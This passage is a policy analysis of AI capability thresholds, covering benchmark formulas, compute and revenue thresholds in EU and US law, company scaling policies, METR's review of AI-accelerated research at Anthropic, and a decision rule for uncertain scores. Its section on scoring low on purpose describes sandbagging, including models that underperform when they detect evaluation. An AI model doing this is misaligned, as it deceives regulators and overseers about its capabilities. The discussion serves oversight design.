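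### A formula for "high-impact capabilities"

The second definition requires a ranking because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) ranks 33 models using four public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options each, drawn from many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a set of competition math problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

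To combine the results into one weighted total, they used principal component analysis, as Krakauer did. The total accounted for 69% of the variation between models. With each test result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The last term sets the average score of the 33 models to zero, so a negative score means below average. GPQA has the largest weight mainly because the models' results on it were closer together, which makes each percentage point count for more. After adjusting for that, the four tests contribute almost equally, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a regulator who wanted something simpler could use a plain average.

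The regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for illustration. Its score is 2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 before rounding the weights.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
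| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models reached the threshold. If the regulator had chosen o1-preview as the reference instead, only two would have. Either choice could fit the Act's wording, because "the most advanced" models could mean the top two or the top nine. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o by July 2025.

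Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, missed the threshold by 0.05. Three or four more correct answers on GPQA, which has 198 questions, would have put it over. A different set of 198 equally hard questions would typically change a score of 42% by more than that, about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions. The legal status of a model this close to the threshold would therefore depend largely on which questions the benchmark's designers happened to write.

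Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their ranking and concluded that it was robust. When they removed MMLU-Pro, for instance, only about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. This supports the ranking as a whole, but a legal threshold depends on the few models near it, and those are the most likely to change places.

The data also had faults, which Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge in what they call a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly scored 73.3% on MATH, slightly above o1-preview. An error like this can distort every model's result, because the method derives its weights from the whole table.

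### Why the formula runs out

The four weights add up to 10.15, so a model that gets the same fraction *x* on every test scores 10.15*x* − 5.25. It reaches GPT-4o's line when *x* is about 61.5%. The maximum score, for a perfect model, is 10.15 − 5.25 = 4.90.

This ceiling makes the formula useless for comparing very strong models, which are the ones Article 3(64) is about. A model that gets 97% on every test scores 4.60 and one that gets 99% scores 4.80, even if the second can complete projects ten times as long. Models have improved so much since these tests were hard that a regulator who kept the 2025 formula would find nearly every new model from a leading company far above GPT-4o's line and bunched near the top.

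Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and would update the tests, the reference model and the testing instructions every six months. They would retire a benchmark as saturated once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum. Some benchmarks contain wrong answers. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, even a model that never made a mistake would score only about 95%, and the benchmark would never qualify for retirement. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum for such benchmarks.

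New benchmarks can also become outdated quickly. The proposal would eventually add tests of AI agents, including a sample of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since abandoned because of contamination.

Updating a legal test every six months would also strain the EU's procedures. A delegated act normally takes effect only after the European Parliament and the member states have had three months to object. If each update needed a delegated act, the tests would be several months old when they took effect. The Commission could avoid some of this delay by putting the method in the law and leaving the list of tests to guidance, but developers would then be less certain what the law required.

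Each update would also end the duties that apply to some models, because models that fall below the new line when the reference model improves would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues rightly treat this as a natural result of the definition. But a threshold meant to prevent harm should not drop a model just because a better one exists. The argument for dropping older models is that they do less additional harm once people have access to stronger ones, and that defences may have improved in the meantime, but the formula does not measure risk.

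### Scoring low on purpose

Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a legal threshold gives them a reason to want low ones, at least on the official test. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that a developer could get low scores by training the model to do badly on certain benchmarks, or by testing a capable model badly, for example with poor tools or too little room to answer. DeepSeek-R1's result shows how much poor testing can lower a score, even by accident.

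To prevent manipulated scores, the proposal would bar developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Officials would look for signs of such training in the data and rely on whistleblowers. The regulator would specify how to run each test. If officials got a much better score using the method a developer claimed to have used, the officials' score would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to worry about their reputations, since customers see the same benchmark scores.

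The reputational argument is the weakest of these. A company that sells mostly to businesses could publish impressive results on other tests and let its official scores look mediocre. Retesting by officials is much stronger, but it requires access to the model and staff who know how to get the best performance from it. Retesting also doesn't help when a model does worse because it detects that it is being evaluated, as some models have in experiments.

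To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would begin with MMLU-Pro alone and exempt any model that scores below 65% (an illustrative figure), which would make evasion easier. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 68.4% on that test and 1.34 overall. A developer with the same results could qualify for the exemption by losing 3.5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, whereas getting below GPT-4o's line would take a loss of more than 10 points on GPQA. Spot checks on exempted models would reduce the temptation to lower scores deliberately.

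Contamination instead inflates scores, so legal duties may apply to a model too early, which is the safer mistake. But if the reference model was trained on the test questions, the threshold will be too high, and capable models with uninflated scores could fall below it.

### Capability without risk, and risk without capability

Both studies measure general ability, which is what the Act's definitions describe. Vanschoren, who also worked on the formula, argues that measuring general ability is not enough. A very capable model can be fairly safe, and a model well behind the leaders can still give effective help with a cyberattack or a weapon. General benchmarks rarely test for either.

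Vanschoren would therefore use two triggers, one for general capability and one for results on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model gives harmful help or behaves in dangerous ways. The safety benchmarks would mainly cover the risks that the Code of Practice already requires companies to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. In 2025 the cybersecurity tests were fairly mature, but tests for manipulation were at an early stage.

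Safety tests can be expensive, particularly those that need human experts, so Vanschoren would reserve the most rigorous ones for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. This saves money but weakens the original argument, because a model that scores poorly on general tests and isn't intended for sensitive uses would avoid the tests most likely to reveal a specific danger. A short, cheap safety test for every general-purpose model would close part of that gap.

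### Computation and revenue in American state laws

American states have avoided capability tests and rely instead on computing power and revenue, which engineers and accountants can check. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Any developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

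New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and also applies to large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

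California and New York set their computation thresholds at ten times the EU's. The EU would therefore presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but neither state would count the same model as a frontier model.

The revenue test is meant to spare start-ups and universities the cost of compliance. It is easy to verify, but a company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. If a new laboratory raised $5 billion from investors and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, it would have almost no revenue in its first year. California would therefore not require the fuller framework, even if the model were the most capable in the world. The EU sets no minimum revenue for systemic-risk models.

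### The case for and against compute thresholds

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that developers and officials can calculate the number in advance and check it afterwards. Burden and colleagues give the standard estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained LLaMA-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12, or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold.

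An official can check a developer's figure for training compute against records of its hardware. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations after 29 days. They would take about nine and a half months to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Hiding that much computing is harder than having a model answer some test questions badly, and the operation count doesn't depend on the harness or on which people the model is compared with.

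Knowing the number in advance also matters because someone may steal the model or start using it inside the company before anyone tests it.

The case against compute thresholds is that computation is only loosely related to what a model can do. In Burden and colleagues' results, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the first table averaged 4.13 on the four abilities, against 3.73 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. The DeepSeek model started as a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that training took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 24 times less than LLaMA's. DeepSeek then trained it further on the written reasoning of a much larger model, a technique known as distillation. Of these two models, an ability cut-off of 4.0 would cover only DeepSeek's, while a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover only LLaMA.

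This shows that a law based on computation can fail to cover a model that reasons better than one it covers. It does not prove that the smaller model is more dangerous. Reasoning practice helps with the kinds of question in these tests, but a larger model usually remembers more facts, which could matter more to someone trying to make a weapon. The calculation also leaves out the computation that went into the larger model that the smaller one learned from.

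Efficiency gains make the problem worse every year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These are the costs of running models, and they also reflect cheaper chips and lower prices, so they don't directly measure how much computation training requires. They are still strong evidence that reaching a given level of ability takes fewer resources over time.

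As training methods and hardware improve, a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models and covers more harmless ones. Suppose better methods cut the training computation needed for some dangerous ability by two-thirds every year. If it took 10^25 FLOP in 2023, it would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would let more companies train ordinary models above the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the dangerous models but also many more harmless ones, while raising it would do the reverse. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for the Commission to amend the threshold, but no single number can correct both errors.

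A threshold based on training FLOP also leaves out computation spent after training. Changing only the reasoning setting could more than triple GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, without changing its training FLOP.

A compute threshold works reasonably well as a first filter, the role Koessler and colleagues recommend for it. The most capable models have generally been among those with the largest training runs, so a high threshold will usually catch a new leading model early. It is much worse at catching smaller models that later reach the same ability. The EU can in principle cover those through its second route, designation by the Commission. The American state laws described here have no equivalent for models below their thresholds.

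### A secret federal benchmark

The US federal government took a different approach in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites companies to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The Washington Times (2026) reported that these are models that reach a certain level of advanced cyber capability. Participation is voluntary, and the order forbids interpreting it as a licensing requirement.

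A working group drawn from the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury is to develop the benchmark. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the benchmark will be secret and the NSA will use it to decide which models qualify. Companies in the scheme can ask whether a model they are still developing is likely to qualify.

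Secrecy deals with two of the problems in the Joint Research Centre proposal, because developers can't train on the questions or learn which ones to fail. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the test measures real hacking ability, whether it has become saturated, or whether the NSA elicited each model's best performance. A company that disagreed with its classification would have little evidence with which to challenge it. That may be tolerable while the scheme is voluntary, but it would be harder to defend if the result triggered a legal duty.

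NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous capability is a more reliable basis for reviewing models than the approach in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. Biden's order relied mainly on computation, with a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The argument is sound for cyberattacks, because the benchmark measures the dangerous capability directly. But it would miss a model that was poor at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens.

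### When "super intelligence" means all AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

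The order gives the term "super intelligence" the definition US law already uses for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. Spam filters and programs that suggest films both meet it.

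"Superintelligence" already had a much narrower meaning. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes it as machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that the president was taking over an existing technical term. In December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that the definition was still causing confusion.

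In its older sense, "superintelligence" could mark a threshold because it would apply to some AI systems and not others. The order's definition can't do this because it covers every AI system. Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover all AI, including spam filters.

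The legal damage is limited so far. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Stanciuc notes that it exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Congress can also define a word however it likes within a particular law. A change to the statutory definition itself would matter more. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition of super intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the current definition of AI. If Congress replaced the current definition with a narrow one, laws that now apply to all AI could cover only the most advanced systems. A broad definition would still do nothing to limit which systems a law covers.

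A law banning superintelligence in the older sense would still need a way to recognise it, which would mean choosing a list of fields and measuring the best person in each.

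## Company thresholds defined by the work of human experts

California requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but each company chooses its own thresholds. Many of these compare a model with people who do a particular job. A model might cross one by giving a novice the help an expert could give, or by doing the work of the company's own researchers.

### Which people the thresholds refer to

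The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities and wants to develop a new weapon. A model crosses this threshold if the team could use it instead of recruiting one of a few hundred top specialists, which such a team would normally have to do.

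For the higher threshold, Anthropic imagines what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. If the company compared each model with the previous one instead of using a fixed date, ten releases could together add a lot of help without any one of them crossing the threshold.

For AI research, companies mostly compare AI with their own staff. The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

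| Company | Doing the work | Speeding up progress | Human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic's whole research staff |
| OpenAI, "High" level | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | – | A mid-career research engineer |
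| OpenAI, "Critical" level | An AI research scientist outperforms human ones | A generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024 | Research scientists |
| Google DeepMind | A model could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Progress becomes substantially faster than in the past | Any AI research team at Google |

These companies could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A model that doubled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one, and Google DeepMind gives no figure. The human groups also change, so if a company hired better researchers, its models would have to do more to cross the threshold, even though the models would be no less dangerous.

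Anthropic evaluates AI research before other kinds of research because AI research is easier to assess and because faster AI progress could make every other danger arrive sooner.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They had scores for unreleased models but did not test those models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

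Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores after it. The second line rises 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give different answers:

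| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other assumptions METR tried | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It might also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

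Anthropic's models may instead have made a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could support this view, since they show one large step when Claude Mythos arrived and little change in pace otherwise. Including the unreleased models makes a single jump much less likely, because their scores keep rising quickly afterwards. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the points also fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is only one person's redrawing of a graph, but it shows how few points there are for choosing between the explanations.

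METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

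The reason for secrecy is plausible, since a cautious company should not publish methods for speeding up AI research. But the secrecy still leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### What would have to be true for the threshold to be met

Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for faster progress requires that the company "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate, and that the automation of research plausibly be a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even further if it continues.

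METR's estimate of 80% is enough to meet the second condition, if it is roughly right. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. AI's share could be much smaller and still be substantial.

The first condition is less secure because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have gone through a slow stretch before late 2025. If its fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. But AI may already have been helping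 in 2025, which would make METR's baseline too high and the measured speed-up too low.

The scores would also have to represent capabilities in general. Some of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, and METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. A company could double its progress on such tasks without doubling its progress on deciding what to research next.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next year. This may be the most important premise for safety, and it is the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

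METR's estimate therefore makes it quite likely that Anthropic was near the threshold, but can't show which side it was on. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Much of the other evidence is about researchers' productivity, which is easier to ask about than the pace of progress. But doubling researchers' productivity does not double the rate at which a company's models improve.

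Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computation and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined effect of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of this progress in one, for a combined effect of 9 × 9 = 81. If computation still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

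Researchers would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If the computing power stays the same, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the labour speed-up. Tripling it therefore requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Applying the same model to other speed-ups gives:

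| Researchers' speed | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today is probably about tenfold, because researchers who move faster use up the easy ideas sooner. All these numbers depend on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If computing power mattered more, researchers would need a larger speed-up to have the same effect.

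In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. That would correspond to slightly more than a doubling of progress in the table, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of their own speed-up, as the experiment with programmers who were slower with AI showed. In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

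An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff suggested a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the survey question was worded and how long people spent answering it. Even if the estimate was accurate, a fourfold gain would raise progress by only about half in this model.

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it requires assuming that the output is comparable over time. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line was as good and as concise as before. That premise is doubtful because AI models can easily write long code, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Even a twofold gain would be far too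 small to meet the threshold by this route.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

Anthropic could also meet the threshold by having models that can replace its research staff. Such models need good judgement about which experiments to run, often called research taste. Evaluators could test this judgement by giving a model and human experts the same open-ended research tasks and comparing how much computing power each needs for experiments. The best human attempt on each task would be a demanding baseline, since a typical expert would presumably do worse.

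Even if a model beat the experts, concluding that it could replace Anthropic's researchers would require assuming that the experts were as good as those researchers and that a few set tasks represent a research programme. The second assumption is much less plausible, because a research team also has to decide which questions are worth asking, notice when a project is failing and coordinate work over months. In METR's November tests, models failed to design useful evaluations and, as Newsroom America reports, did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

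Such a test would be better evidence of how much AI could speed up research. Suppose an AI used computing power twice as efficiently as the experts, which is like having twice as much of it for experiments. If the gain applied to all of a company's experiments, algorithmic progress in Cotra's model would be about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Choosing better experiments would therefore not double the pace of progress by itself, but it could add to the gains from faster coding.

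### When AI writes the code but progress stays steady

The share of code that AI writes, another possible measure, can rise without any change in the pace of progress. For example, AI could write most of a company's code while the scores of the company's models kept rising at the old rate.

The steady scores would be fairly good evidence that the company had not crossed a threshold like Google DeepMind's for faster progress, because that threshold depends on the pace of progress, not on who writes the code. They would be weaker evidence that AI contributed little, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady.

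### From "not yet" to "imminently"

Anthropic's position changed within three months. In August, its public risk report put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version and found that it gave a central estimate just below 2, with a note that the true figure might be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

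The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the error in either number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. It also agreed with Anthropic that the models posed little risk of catastrophe, so a model can apparently cross this threshold well before it becomes dangerous.

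In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met before progress has doubled, because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Such a declaration would rest on Anthropic's forecast about its own future models. The company knows more about them than anyone else, but outsiders can't test the forecast, and the company has reasons to overstate or understate it, since faster progress may please investors but may also lead regulators to write new rules. Still, counting expected progress is sensible when safeguards take months to build, because a company that waited for a doubling to show clearly across several generations of models would start too late.

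### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Companies have also taken precautions when they were unsure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it calls ASL-3, which include stronger security against theft and filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. That July, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

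These decisions determine whether a test has to show danger or safety. A poor test delays safeguards if the company needs proof of danger before adding them, but brings them forward if it needs proof of safety to go without them. Having to prove safety therefore gives the company a reason to improve the test.

The same problem soon arose with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which in February 2026 was still the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

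By June, METR (2026) had given Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model it had tested, 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR could not settle the question with test scores, so it based this judgment on trends and observed mistakes.

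### Changing the threshold as models approach it

Companies have repeatedly revised their frameworks as their models improved. Some of Anthropic's changes made the rules clearer or added protection. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into two levels and added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Other changes made the rules easier to satisfy. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic made what it described as a minor change to its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

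Anthropic has also changed the human comparison group for AI research. In its July 2026 policy, the standard for replacing people is the company's entire research staff rather than an entry-level researcher. Anthropic adopted this much higher bar soon after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that its models met the old one. In the company's defence, the new policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the work of the organisations that rely on them. This covers much of the danger that the old threshold was meant to address, and it doesn't depend on whether a model can do a junior researcher's whole job.

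The February version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it had always meant the pace of progress. In Cotra's model, doubling productivity speeds up progress by only about a fifth, and doubling the pace of progress takes a ninefold gain in productivity. A reader who thought the threshold referred to productivity would have expected the safeguards far too early.

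METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was small and poorly framed, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Such acceleration counts under the current policy even if people still do part of the work.

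The largest change was to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy such a model only after putting the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, the company separated the measures it will take regardless of what others do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. For automated AI research, its own plans include security projects, detailed logs of AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends that the industry also show that even states could not steal or misuse the models, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

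Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful competitors. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument has some force, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. Critics reply that each leading company can say the same about the others, so none of them ever has to stop. Outsiders also have little reason to rely on a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep.

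Competition may justify a weaker response to crossing a threshold, but it doesn't justify changing how a company measures whether it has crossed one. Anthropic accepts that companies should not be the final judges of their own safety and recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's case is good enough.

Some company scientists have begun to consider limits that need no human comparison. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out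 the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much better at AI research.

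## Setting a threshold when the measurements are uncertain

Anthropic's policy lets the company declare a threshold met before progress has doubled, which risks a false alarm to avoid a miss. Whether that is sensible depends on how uncertain the measurement is and how much harm each mistake would do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule. When the measurement contains error, the rule must also specify how close to the threshold a result has to be to count as meeting it.

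### A rule for acting on an uncertain score

Let *c* be a model's true level of some capability and *T* the level at which it becomes dangerous. Nobody can observe *c* directly, so testers rely on a measured level *m*, which equals *c* plus a random error with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. Officials can make two mistakes. A false alarm applies a duty to a model that is really below *T*, with a loss of *F* from wasted effort and delayed products. A miss leaves a model above *T* uncovered, with a loss of *M*.

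If *p* is the probability that *c* exceeds *T*, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*F*, because acting is a mistake only if the model is below *T*. The expected cost of not acting is *pM*. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is at least (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, officials should act at a probability of 50%. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, they should act at 1/20, or 5%.

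The same formula appears in other fields. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain a classic rule that doctors should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the harm of treating someone who is not. *B* and *H* correspond to *M* and *F*. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same formula for approving a manufacturing process.

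To turn the probability into a test score, assume that the errors follow a bell curve and that officials know nothing about the model except its score. The possible values of *c* then form a bell curve centred on *m*. Five per cent of such a curve lies more than 1.645σ above its centre, so the probability that *c* exceeds *T* reaches 5% when

*m* = *T* − 1.645σ

For a dangerous level of 100, the trigger is about 92 when σ is 5 and about 84 when σ is 10. Other cost ratios give other triggers:

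| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Act when the probability reaches | Trigger if σ = 5 | Trigger if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 20% | 96 | 92 |
| 19 | 5% | 92 | 84 |
| 99 | 1% | 88 | 77 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 85 | 69 |

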